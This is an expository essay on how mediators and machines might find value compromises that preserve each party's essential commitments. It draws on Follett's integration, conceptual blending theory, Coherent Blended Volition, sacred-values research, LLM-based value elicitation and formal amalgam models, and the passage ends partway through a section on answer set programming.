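# Can machines invent value compromises that preserve what each party cares about most?

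## What a value compromise is and how blending differs from averaging

A value compromise is a settlement between parties who disagree about what matters. Measurement can't settle a dispute about religious dress in schools or access to medical records, because each side holds a commitment that the other does not share. Both sides still have to live under one policy, so they usually look for a point between their positions. Sometimes, though, a new arrangement exists that gives each side what it cares about most. Writers on management, creativity and artificial intelligence have each tried to define such an arrangement and explain how to find one.

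An *essential* is a commitment that a party would not give up in a settlement, whatever it gained in return. A *value blend* is a new arrangement or principle built from the values of two or more parties, rather than an average of their positions or a trade between them.

### Four settlements of one dispute

Family doctors in Britain hold a detailed record for every citizen. *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025), from the Bennett Institute, a research group at Oxford, explains that people quarrel over these records because the breadth and depth that make them so useful for research also make them a substantial privacy risk. Suppose a privacy party wants no outsider to read a record that identifies a patient, while a research party wants studies to draw on everyone's data.

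They could split the difference by giving researchers half of the records. The privacy party would then lose outright for half the population. The research party would lose too, and how badly would depend on which half it got. If patients choose for themselves, those who consent may differ from the rest. *REPRESENT*, a Swiss study of more than 40,000 people admitted to hospital in one year, found that 64% had not given consent. Those who had were older and better off, more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease, and less likely to have dementia. A dementia study that used only the consenters' records would miss a disproportionate share of patients with dementia. Not all studies find such a bias. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review, includes three opt-in studies that found no significant difference in age, sex or income. A lottery would avoid the bias, but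 it would leave researchers with only about half the cases of a rare disease, and it would expose patients who object.

The parties could also trade. The privacy party lets researchers read the records and in return gets something it wants on another issue, such as a ban on selling data to insurers. A trade makes sense when each side cares more about the issue on which it gains than the one on which it yields, and much of ordinary politics works this way. Trading fails when one side would have to give up something essential to it. If the privacy party would reject any settlement that lets outsiders read records, no concession on another issue would win its agreement.

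Averaging starts from people's preferences instead of from bargaining. Let *x* be the share of records that outsiders may read, and suppose that of 100 people, 70 want *x* = 0 and 30 want *x* = 1. Minimizing the average distance from what people want gives 0, so the majority gets all it wants. Minimizing the average squared distance gives 0.3, and minimizing the largest distance gives 0.5, the same result as splitting the difference. The result depends on the kind of average, but it is always a value of *x* between 0 and 1.

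England's OpenSAFELY, a software platform for analysing sensitive data, is an arrangement that is not on that line. It leaves the records where they are. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and the researchers get back only aggregated tables and graphs. According to OpenSAFELY, they never need to see real patient data. *Unlocking the value of health data in the midst of a pandemic*, an account by the regional health-research body NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley, reports that approved researchers have been able to query the data of around 58 million people this way.

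The line from 0 to 1 depended on a hidden assumption that a study can draw on a record only if some outsider reads it. Let *y* be the share of people whose data the studies draw on. The privacy party cares about *x* and the research party about *y*. If *x* and *y* must be equal, every gain for one party is a loss for the other. If they can differ, *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 gives both parties what they asked for. Any of the three averages would have picked this point if someone had proposed it, so the rule for choosing was not the problem.

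The real case is less clear-cut than the algebra, because OpenSAFELY's *Security levels* states that some staff at the company that holds the records, and a small number of the platform's developers, have access to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace identities. Whether the privacy party's condition holds therefore depends on whether those people count as outsiders and whether such data can still identify anyone. The platform's team also consulted patients' groups and privacy advocates. NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley say the aim was to make the approach "acceptable to all", which does not establish that everyone accepted it. The wider dispute continues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), an article in which the British campaign group medConfidential speaks well of secure research environments but still complains that researchers are working around patients'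 choices. A rule against reading a record does not protect what matters most to someone who wants a say in which studies use it.

### Compromise and integration

In *Constructive Conflict*, the American management writer Mary Parker Follett (1925) distinguished three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, the sides split the difference, each giving up something so that work can go on. In integration, they find a solution in which both desires have a place.

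Follett's example comes from the Harvard Library, where another reader in a small room wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where no one was sitting. Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off, and the other reader wanted more air and did not care which window it came through. A half-open window would have given Follett a draught and the other reader too little air. The story later reached far more people through *Getting to Yes*, the 1981 negotiation handbook. Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett* points out that the handbook credits her for it only in the acknowledgements.

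Follett had two complaints against compromise. The first was that people who give up part of what they want will sooner or later try to get the rest, so the conflict returns in another form. She gave no count of cases to support this and only suggested watching industrial and international disputes. Her second complaint, which is easier to check, was that compromise rewards people for hiding what they want. In one Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. The employers learned nothing from that figure about what the women thought they should be paid. The midpoint between $9 and $22.40 is $15.70, which reflects bargaining tactics as much as need.

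Her remedy was to find the real demand behind the stated one and to break large demands into parts. This happened to *x* and *y* above, where "access to records" turned out to be two demands, one about reading and one about coverage, that everybody had treated as one.

Follett's definition of integration is too strong. She wrote that neither side has had to sacrifice anything, but researchers who use OpenSAFELY give up the ability to browse the records and follow up what looks odd. A safer definition is that neither side loses anything essential, though either may lose other things. Follett was more careful about how often integration is possible, claiming only that people could integrate often if they saw the advantages. "I do not say that there is no tragedy in life," she wrote. She did not explain in any detail how people get from two well-understood demands to a solution like opening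 the window in the next room.

### Conceptual blending

The theory of conceptual blending, from cognitive science, offers a partial answer. Blending combines selected parts of two ideas into a new one that has structure neither had alone. Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner began to study it systematically in 1993. In *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (2003), they treat it as a basic mental operation, used in grammar and jokes as much as in science.

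Eppe, Maclean and colleagues (2018) work through the stock example, the houseboat, in *A computational framework for conceptual blending*. There are two *inputs*, the ideas that go into the blend. In one, a resident lives in a house on land. In the other, a passenger rides in a boat on water. A mapping pairs resident with passenger, house with boat, living in with riding in, and land with water. The pairs point to a *generic space*, the abstract structure that both inputs share, which here is a person inside an object that rests on some medium.

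In the next step, selective projection, the blend takes the water from the boat and the "living in" relation from the house. It leaves out the land under the house because one object cannot rest on land and water at once. The result is neither the union of the two inputs, which would contradict itself, nor their intersection, which would just be the generic space.

A blend has *emergent structure*, meaning features that neither input has, and this arises in three ways. Composition puts the selected pieces together, so that one person is now both resident and passenger. Completion adds what people already know about similar situations, for example that a floating home needs a mooring and someone will probably charge for it. Elaboration means imagining what follows, for instance that the occupants can change neighbourhood without changing house. The boat race that Fauconnier and Turner took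 from a sailing magazine better shows how much can emerge. In 1993 a catamaran sailed from San Francisco to Boston on the course a clipper had taken in 1853, and the magazine reported that the crew were "barely maintaining a 4.5 day lead" over the clipper. Neither voyage was a race, so the race exists only in the blend, but it supports a correct conclusion about which boat was faster and by roughly how much.

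A single-scope blend combines two inputs with different organising frames but keeps only one of the frames. A double-scope blend keeps essential parts of both, and Fauconnier and Turner hold that such blends can resolve clashes between fundamentally different inputs. The parallel with value conflicts is close, since domination by one party looks like a single-scope blend and integration would have to be double-scope.

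OpenSAFELY fits the pattern fairly well, although nobody needs the theory to understand the platform. The inputs are a confidential record and a study of a whole population. Both involve a body of information and a person with some right to learn from it. The arrangement keeps the privacy rule that outsiders do not read records and the full coverage that research needs, but leaves out the researcher's own copy of the data. The emergent part is that people write programs for data they have never seen, which neither demand contains. The arrangement also produces a public trail, because the platform logs every query on the doctors' data and anyone can inspect the code, as NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley note.

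Two features of the theory cause trouble when the inputs are people's values. First, the same inputs allow many blends. House and boat also yield a boathouse, an amphibious vehicle, and a livable boat for transporting livable boats. In *Style as a Choice of Blending Principles*, Goguen and Harrell had a program list the combinations of two very small descriptions, and it produced 48 that kept every statement in the inputs and 736 that did not. Second, a blend can leave out parts of its inputs. The houseboat loses the house's plot of land, and the theory's account of it includes no party who could refuse. If the land were the one thing a party could not give up, the houseboat would be a bad settlement.

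### From extrapolated volition to blended volition

The proposal to blend people's values, while letting those people refuse the blend, comes out of a debate about what goals to give a very powerful AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such a system should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up farther together. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really out of a hatred that Fred hopes one day to be free of. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

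The AI would extrapolate each person's volition from a model of their mind, then look for wishes on which many people's volitions agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might yield to a strong and clear one of 10%. He also thought the system should need far more agreement to do something than to refrain from it.

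Ben Goertzel, who works on general-purpose AI, was wary of giving a machine that job. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he retold the story with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie. The machine examines Fred's mind, finds that Susie reminds him of his mother, and concludes that he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel supposed that most people would resent being told this. His own scheme took people's current goals and beliefs and searched for a single set that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, evidence for the beliefs, and average similarity to the sets held across the population.

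Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt replaced the word "aggregated" with "blended", explaining that the old name was too easy to misread as an average of different views, which they had never intended. The misreading was understandable, since one of the four counts was an average. They also changed more than the name. The same paper illustrates the older scheme with the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians. Aggregation drops that desire from humanity's values because it is presumably uncommon and fits badly with the rest. Losing it does no harm, but a value that is essential to a minority is also uncommon, and a search for average similarity could drop it in the same way.

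The new scheme, Coherent Blended Volition, borrows the conceptual blend from Fauconnier and Turner and adds a role for the people whose views are being blended. The blend should combine the most essential elements of their divergent views into a compact, harmonious whole. Because they will all have to live with the result, each of them has to agree that it captures "enough of the essence of their own view".

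Goertzel and Pitt gave several reasons for preferring this to extrapolation. They argued that Yudkowsky's formula could be programmed in many ways, and that choosing among them would take many subtle human judgments, so people would still be making the decision. They also saw no strong reason to expect that people's extrapolated wishes would converge, or that people would understand the result if they did. The point about convergence is fair, though Yudkowsky's essay partly provides for it by requiring that the attempt "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate. An approach that depends on everyone's agreement faces the same risk, because people may fail to agree on a blend.

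The deepest difference is who defines the collective values. Goertzel and Pitt held that people should do this together, over the internet and in long exchanges with those they would normally avoid, rather than delegate it to "a machine optimization process". Their model was a method, described in Adam Kahane's *Solving Tough Problems*, that helped bring a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa. People with opposed views work through possible futures together in great detail. In doing so, they come to understand one another, move from abstract slogans to concrete situations, and find ideas that nobody with a single point of view would have had. The case is suggestive, but it is only one case, and the paper does not measure how much the method contributed. In a supporting role, an AI might moderate the discussion, or summarise the views of an anonymous panel between rounds and pick out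 the conflicts for the next one.

The paper leaves open how any of this would produce a blend. The relevant passage, headed "Musings on concrete manifestations", names some existing tools but gives no procedure for turning two conflicting views into a candidate settlement.

There is also no test of "enough". Goertzel and Pitt require in one place that everybody agree, and in another that the parties agree "to some extent". LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, a short encyclopedia entry, takes the strict reading, describing a solution "with which no human would disagree". On that reading, one person in eight billion can block the blend. On the looser reading, the blend could count as a success even if a party lost something essential. Either way, the only evidence is what people say about the text they are shown, and people sometimes approve of a text without seeing what it commits them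 to.

The two gaps raise separate questions about machines. The first is whether a machine can generate value blends, which means taking what two parties care about and coming up with something like the window in the next room. The second is whether it can evaluate them, which means distinguishing a settlement that keeps both parties' essentials from one that only sounds as if it does. Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at the other. The program that combined house and boat 784 times produced many candidates but could not identify which of them anyone would want to live in.

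## Finding out what each party cares about most

People in a dispute usually start with demands and rarely explain at first what they could not give up. Before combining two parties' values, a mediator or machine must turn those demands into a record of what each party wants, how much it wants each thing, and which losses would make it reject a settlement.

### From positions to interests

A *position* is what a party demands, and an *interest* is its reason for demanding it. In Follett's library, the positions were to open the window and to keep it shut, but opening a window in the next room served both interests, which were more air and no north wind. A list of positions leaves out solutions like this one, because a position usually names only one way of serving the interest behind it.

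Suppose that, in the dispute over patient records, the privacy party first demands that a hospital's records stay in the building, and the research party demands its own copies. Taken at face value, these demands leave little to discuss except how many records to copy. A mediator who asks for reasons learns that the privacy party mostly wants to stop outsiders from reading about patients they could identify, and also wants researchers to leave out anyone who withdraws. The research party wants studies that include every patient and results that other scientists can check. It wants copies mainly because they would help with both.

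| | Statement | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy party** | | |
| p1 | No outsider reads an identifiable record without consent | 3 |
| p2 | No study uses a withdrawn record | 2 |
| p3 | Records stay in the hospital | 1 |
| **Research party** | | |
| r1 | Every study draws on every patient's record | 3 |
| r2 | Others can recheck the results | 2 |
| r3 | Researchers hold copies of the records | 1 |

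A *priority* is a number for how important a statement is to the party that holds it, with higher numbers for more important statements. The two opening demands, p3 and r3, ended up with the lowest priorities. They stay on the list because each party would still prefer to have its demand met.

The record must also include the background fact that some patients refuse consent or withdraw. In a hospital where nobody did either, r1 and p2 could both hold, but a single withdrawal puts them in conflict. Any attempt to combine the six statements has to deal with that conflict.

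The priorities do not show which statements are essential. A 3 means that p1 matters more to the privacy party than p2 does, but the party might still give up p1 in exchange for enough of something else. To find out, the mediator has to ask whether the party would accept a settlement that gave it everything else it wanted, and more, but not p1. If the privacy party says no, and the research party says the same about r1, each has claimed that one statement is essential. Whether to believe such a claim, and what to do about it, depends partly on how people behave when someone asks them to trade a value they call absolute.

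### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists call such a commitment a *sacred value*. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define it as a value that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. In their first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged a list of transactions. Some were routine, such as buying a house or paying a cleaner. Others put a price on things many people think nobody should sell, such as votes, organs for transplant or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, these taboo trade-offs averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. The libertarians in the sample expressed little outrage at either kind.

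So neither the subject of a dispute nor its age shows who holds a sacred value about it. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes work by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues on Iran's nuclear programme, which had become sacred despite having no long religious or historical significance. A machine using a fixed list of sacred topics would have missed this issue.

The second experiment by Tetlock and colleagues examined what people refuse to compare. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, saving Johnny would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to an equally sick six-year-old boy. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. Long thought lowered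 readers' outrage from 4.37 to 3.18 when he was choosing between two children, but raised it from 3.23 to 4.48 when he was choosing between a child and money. In the taboo version, readers were more outraged by long thought even when Robert saved Johnny (3.43, against 1.51 when he saved him quickly).

These readers objected to weighing a life against a budget, but not to weighing one life against another. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because people rule out the trade. In their experiments, difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns. For an interviewer, a quick, angry refusal may therefore be a better sign of an essential than long hesitation, though people can also fake anger.

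Researchers disagree about how firm these refusals are. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict what they proclaim, and Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Some psychologists have concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred". Much of the evidence, though, came from American students answering questions about situations they would never face.

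Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with more at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question, which included land, Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return. But 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees went further and rejected any trade-off, however great the benefit to their own people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists.

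Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In the basic version of one experiment with settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees, and there would be two states. The second version added a material incentive of $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead added a symbolic concession, in which the Palestinians gave up any claim to their right of return, "which is sacred to them". Since Israel would take in no refugees under any version, this concession changed nothing in practice.

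The material incentive reduced opposition among people who opposed compromise but were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, whereas it increased absolutists' anger and support for violent opposition. The symbolic concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among absolutist Palestinian students, and cut the odds of intense support for violence by 75% among absolutist settlers. It did not make people more confident that the deal would be successfully implemented, so the absolutists do not seem to have seen it as a practical gain.

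The deals were hypothetical, so nobody had to turn down real money. Ginges and colleagues also measured anger and support for violence, and someone who is less angry about a deal may still reject it. But the contrast between the two groups is hard to explain if everyone was simply holding out for a better price. Both groups also appeared in the same populations, so a record that listed the land as essential to "the settlers" would have misdescribed more than half of the sample.

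### What a price leaves out

Many methods for choosing a settlement give every outcome a score and add the scores up. If the privacy party's score is the sum of the priorities of the statements that hold, a settlement that keeps only p1 scores 3, and so does one that loses p1 but keeps p2 and p3. The method treats the two as equally good, although the party has said it would reject the second. Under this method, any side payment worth more than three points would also make up for the loss of p1.

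Raising the priority of p1 to 100 only increases how much a party must gain on its other priorities to offset losing p1. An infinite priority would rule out that trade, but a party with two essentials would then score infinity whether it kept both or only one.

The better method keeps essentials out of the sum. It first discards every settlement that breaks an essential, then compares the scores of the rest. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, make the same distinction in a general scheme for regulating artificial systems. They treat norms as constraints that conduct either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives that it can promote to varying degrees. The system looks for the most valuable action that satisfies the norms. If no action does, the system has found a conflict that compensating one side more will not resolve.

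Sileno and Zurek warn that a hard constraint may exclude very valuable options, and that someone may have misread it or it may no longer be appropriate. If a mediator wrongly lists p3 as essential, the method rules out every settlement in which a record leaves the hospital, including some that the privacy party would have welcomed. If the mediator misses p1, the method may recommend a settlement the party will refuse. Small errors do less harm in scores than in constraints, so the essentials most need checking.

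The peace-deal experiments add a reason for finding the essentials early. *Reframing Sacred Values*, an article on the same conflict, argues against the conventional advice to leave sacred values until last or get round them with sufficient material incentives, because people see the offer as an insult. A machine that started by searching for the right compensation could make a dispute worse before it had learned what the dispute was about. It would also overlook proposals that are easy to make and might help. For example, if the research party publicly acknowledged that patients are entitled to refuse, the privacy party would gain nothing material, so a method that counted only material benefits would value the acknowledgement at zero.

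### Value cards and the moral graph

Language models can do some of the interviewing. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes moral graph elicitation, a process meant to produce guidance for training AI systems. The paper borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend wants a place that is open and allows for intimacy, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what the person cherishes.

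A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews each participant and writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. The list makes vague words specific. Two people who both say "honesty" can get different cards, because one looks for gaps in the evidence and the other asks whether the words feel authentic. The chatbot usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to in similar choices. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule is meant to make possible, to move from the person's position to the interest behind it. If that fails, it asks for a story from the person's own life or about somebody they admire. The participant can edit the card until satisfied.

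Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. About 97% of participants ended up with a values card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process.

The second stage arranges the cards in a *moral graph*. GPT-4 writes stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm devised for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to an arrow from a value that has many arrows pointing to it. This can help a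 value that comes from a small group. Sixty of the chats were with people who had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ordering as more participants took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

The method's most ingenious step, looking for the value beneath a slogan, is also a weakness when it is used to settle disputes. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that conflicts between values are often illusory because one of the "values" is really an ideological slogan, and the value beneath it may not conflict with anything. They report that even participants who began with "Abortion is murder" reached a card. For some of them, the slogan may well have stood for a concern that others could share. But someone who believes it literally may be unwilling to give up the rule itself. A card about, say, helping the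 girl find older people with more life experience would then have removed the conflict by leaving out what that person cared about most.

One piece of evidence against this worry is that people whose opening messages were more ideological were no less likely to say that their values expressed what they cared about. But that question doesn't test whether anything is missing, and a person can recognise every line on a card without noticing what it leaves out. The arrows don't identify what matters most either, because an arrow shows only that one value was judged wiser than another, not that its holder would refuse to lose it. An interviewer would have to ask about that separately.

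Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story from GPT-4 could sway participants, and that they have tested the process only on Americans. They claim only that the process is robust to well-meaning participants, such as people repeating a slogan they have not thought much about, but a party that is bargaining has reasons to be less candid.

### Inferring values from conversation

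A machine could infer people's values from what they have already said, without interviewing them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with 20 people who chatted for about a month with a bot called Day. The bot was instructed to be a good friend, with no mention of values. The participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, and a language model used the chats to answer it on their behalf.

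On a six-point scale, the model matched people's own answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two numbers picked at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model had learned something, but not much. It did best on personal achievement and care for people close to them, with exact matches of 46.0% and 47.6%. It matched only 19.0% of answers on respect for tradition and 14.3%, below the random rate, on compliance with rules. This is a serious weakness in a mediator, because many public disputes begin over tradition and rules.

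Participants rejected some of the inferences. One man had rated being wealthy at 5, but the model gave it a 2, citing a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. He said the connection felt "super forced". The model gave a woman a 6 for wanting to avoid shame after she told Day that she existed as if embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3, and explained that she did not really care what other people thought of her.

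In a more worrying case, a man had rated the stability of his country at 5. The subject never came up in his chats, so the model gave it a 2 and explained, in his voice, that he did not really think about it. After reading this, he began to agree. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias. In the hospital dispute, if a patient never mentioned withdrawing, a model might list p2 as unimportant and then persuade the patient that this was right.

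A simple partial remedy is to record silence separately from indifference. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present their values differently in different relationships, has its models enter a special code when a conversation does not touch on a value, and allows the lowest rating only when the person actively rejects the value or acts against it. The ratings are still imprecise. Across 12 models and 245 conversations, two models rating the same value in the same conversation differed on average by 0.84 points on a five-point scale, which could put p2 level with p1. Even when models agree, they may share the same mistakes.

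People's own answers are not a perfect standard. When the participants compared the two value profiles without knowing which was which, 75% preferred the one from their own questionnaire, but 25% preferred the model's. Some had misread questions, and one thought that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of any scale. The way someone asks also affects the answer. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences and that any method of collecting them can misrepresent them. They conclude that the results should inform a decision and not bind anyone. They are writing about whole populations, but the same caution suits a list of what one party cares about most.

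Asking people directly still looks like the better use of effort. Yun and colleagues had a model answer personal and political questions as each participant would. Its answers scored 77% for likeness when it had a month of chats to draw on, 73% when it had only the 19 questionnaire scores, and 51% when it had random values. The chats date from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about the kebab, but no model can reliably recover a commitment that a person has never expressed. The model could sensibly draft the record and show the remarks behind each entry, and the party could then correct it before seeing any proposed settlement.

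### Parties who call everything essential

The errors so far have been unintentional, but a party that knows how a mediator will use the record has a reason to distort it, as the wage negotiators did when they asked for $22.40. Suppose each party can give a statement any score from 0 to 10, and the mediator picks the settlement with the highest total. Researchers who care only a little about holding copies can give r3 a 10, and the privacy party can respond by giving p3 a 10. Soon all six statements have a 10, and the scores no longer show which ones matter most to each party.

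Limiting each party's priority points discourages exaggeration. In the table above, each party has six points to divide among its three statements. If the research party raises r3 from 1 to 3, it has to take two points from r1 or r2, and so risks losing something it cares about more. A party that insists all its statements matter equally has to give each one two points, which doesn't help it if it actually has a favourite.

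The budget does not always make honesty the best policy. Nobody in the privacy party objects to r2, the rechecking of results. If the research party knows this, it can expect to get r2 without giving it any points and move those two points to r3. Its statement of 3, 0 and 3 would fit the budget but misrepresent its priorities. This is harder to do if both parties divide their points before seeing each other's statements, though old opponents can often guess them. Equal budgets also assume that the parties have the same amount at stake, which a patient with a stigmatising diagnosis might well dispute.

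Points cannot settle which statements are essential, because a party could allocate them honestly and still claim a right to veto all three. A mediator could allow each party only one essential statement, but some parties really have two, and this rule would discard one. It is safer to ask more questions when a party claims a second or third. The mediator can also look at past conduct. If the hospital has sent records to an outside billing firm for years and the privacy party knew and never complained, p3 is probably not essential to that party, even if the party now says it is.

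Another test is to ask each party about concrete cases, which a language model can easily produce. Would the privacy party reject a settlement because an encrypted backup sat in another building? Would the researchers abandon a study because one patient in a thousand had withdrawn? If the answer is no, r1 is not essential as worded, though a less demanding version of it may be. The one question to avoid is how much money it would take to change their minds. A party that is bluffing would treat the question as the start of a negotiation, while a sincere one would hear the kind of offer that made the absolutists angrier.

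## Generating blends with logic

A list of statements with priorities, like the one for the records dispute, is close to what a logic program takes as input. Starting in the late 1990s, a small group of computer scientists worked on turning conceptual blending into a procedure for such lists. Their test cases were boats, chords and theorems, but they faced the same problem as a mediator, because the two inputs contradict each other and the program has to determine what to give up.

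### Gluing two theories together

The original mathematical model came from Joseph Goguen, whose program with Harrell had combined house and boat 784 times. Goguen treated each input as a *theory* in the logician's sense, which is a list of kinds of thing, names for particular things, relations between them, and axioms, which are statements that hold. In *Formal Notation for Conceptual Blending* (2001), he writes out the houseboat this way. The house theory has two axioms, that the resident lives in the house and that the house is on land. The generic space has one axiom, that a person uses an object.

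Two mappings connect the generic space to the inputs. One sends "use" to living in, and the other sends it to riding. Both must preserve structure, so if the person uses the object in the generic space, the resident must live in the house. Goguen at first included a generic "medium" too, but had to remove it because one mapping sent it to land and the other to water.

```
                  blend
                ↗       ↖
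           house         boat
                ↖       ↗
              generic space
```

Each arrow in the diagram is a mapping. Two routes lead from the generic space to the blend, one through the resident and one through the passenger, and both must map "person" to the same individual. The resident and the passenger therefore become one person on the houseboat.

Many combinations meet that requirement, including some with extra material that neither input calls for. The *colimit* is the combination that puts the two theories side by side, glues together every pair that the generic space identifies, and adds nothing else. Formally, a combination C is the colimit if, for every other combination D that respects the same gluing, exactly one mapping from C to D agrees with the rest of the diagram. If C contained anything superfluous, some D would allow several such mappings or none.

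Goguen points out that changing the names in these theories leaves their formal meaning the same, and that the descriptions "do not even try to capture meaning in any deep human sense". A program that blends a theory of privacy with a theory of research would behave the same way if someone replaced "reads" with "paints" throughout. Any fact about reading that should affect the blend has to be stated in the axioms.

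A plain colimit is too rigid for blending because it keeps everything from both inputs, adds nothing, and gives only one result. Schorlemmer and Plaza (2019), in *A Uniform Model of Computational Conceptual Blending*, illustrate what blending needs with an old riddle. A monk climbs a mountain path between sunrise and sunset, resting when he likes. Some days later he walks down the same path, again starting at sunrise. Is there a spot that he passes at the same time of day on both trips? There is, which is easy to see if both walks are imagined on the same day, since a monk going up must meet a monk coming down. The blend merges the two days and the two paths but keeps two copies of the monk, although he is the same man in both inputs. A program that merged everything the inputs share would have only one monk and miss the answer.

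Goguen's remedy was to allow partial mappings, which leave some of an input behind, and to rank a mapping higher if it carries more across. The ranking rules out the empty theory, which would otherwise qualify as a blend because every route to it agrees, even though it keeps nothing from the inputs. Several quite different blends can still each be the best of their kind, which Goguen regarded as an advantage because house and boat do have several good blends. A practical drawback, noted by Schorlemmer and Plaza, is that no software exists for computing with ranked mappings, whereas several tools compute ordinary colimits.

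### Amalgams

A second model produces similar blends without partial mappings. It comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by adapting solutions to old ones. An *amalgam* is a consistent combination of two descriptions, each made general enough to fit the other.

The standard example blends a red French sedan with a blue German minivan. *Generalising* a description means replacing it with one that covers more cases. The red French sedan can become a red European sedan, and the blue German minivan can become a coloured German car. *Unification* combines these two into the most general description that has all the information in both, a red German sedan. *Anti-unification* finds the most specific description that covers both inputs. For the original cars, this is a coloured European car, which serves as the generic space and shows how far generalising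 needs to go.

In symbols, write G ⊑ I when G is at least as general as I, and ⊔ for unification. Let G be the anti-unification of the inputs I₁ and I₂. Then A is an amalgam of I₁ and I₂ if there are generalisations J₁ and J₂ such that

G ⊑ J₁ ⊑ I₁, G ⊑ J₂ ⊑ I₂, and A = J₁ ⊔ J₂ is consistent.

This definition allows many amalgams. Suppose each word has just one more general version. The colour can then be red, blue or merely coloured, and the other two features also have three options each, which makes 27 amalgams. One is the unchanged red French sedan, because the definition allows all of the minivan's specific features to be dropped. Another is the coloured European car, which is consistent with both inputs but conveys very little. If the inputs were two parties' values, the first would be a total victory for one side and the second a platitude. The definition accepts both, so anyone who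 wants a fair or useful amalgam has to add that requirement separately.

Schorlemmer and Plaza proved that the two models are essentially equivalent. Intuitively, leaving a statement behind while mapping an input into the blend has the same effect as deleting the statement first and then mapping the rest. Their first theorem shows that every amalgam is also a best blend in Goguen's sense, assuming that the mappings out of the generic space leave nothing behind and that every mapping has an image, meaning a smallest part of its target that contains everything it reaches. The converse needs stronger assumptions, namely that every finite diagram has a colimit and that any mapping that merges nothing and misses nothing is reversible. Some formal languages don't satisfy these conditions, so a program that computes amalgams in them can miss some of Goguen's blends. But such a program can use the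 existing tools for ordinary colimits.

### Renaming, removing and testing

Eppe and colleagues built a program based on the amalgam model. It takes *prioritised specifications* as input, which are theories like Goguen's in which every element, including each axiom, has a priority.

The program first looks for elements of one input that it can rename after elements of the other, starting with high-priority elements. For example, "passenger" becomes "resident" and "ride" becomes "live in". The kinds of thing involved must match, so a link between an object and a medium cannot take the name of a link between an object and a person. The program can leave out some possible matches, which is how it reaches the boathouse, where the boat takes the place of the resident.

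Next the program removes whatever one input has and the other lacks, low priorities first, until the two are identical, which gives the generic space. The intermediate stages matter more than the generic space, because each removal leaves a slightly more general version of an input, and the program builds its blends from those versions. *ASP, Amalgamation, and the Conceptual Blending Workflow*, by Eppe, Maclean and colleagues, describes an earlier system that could alternate between renaming and removal. That system's search kept reaching the same generic space by different routes, so the 2018 version finishes renaming before it removes anything.

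The search uses *answer set programming*. The programmer writes rules, and a solver returns every set of facts that the rules support. For example, given the rules "keep r1 if p2 is out" and "keep p2 if r1 is out", the solver returns two answers, one with r1 and one with p2. This method suits blending, where each renaming or removal changes which others are possible.

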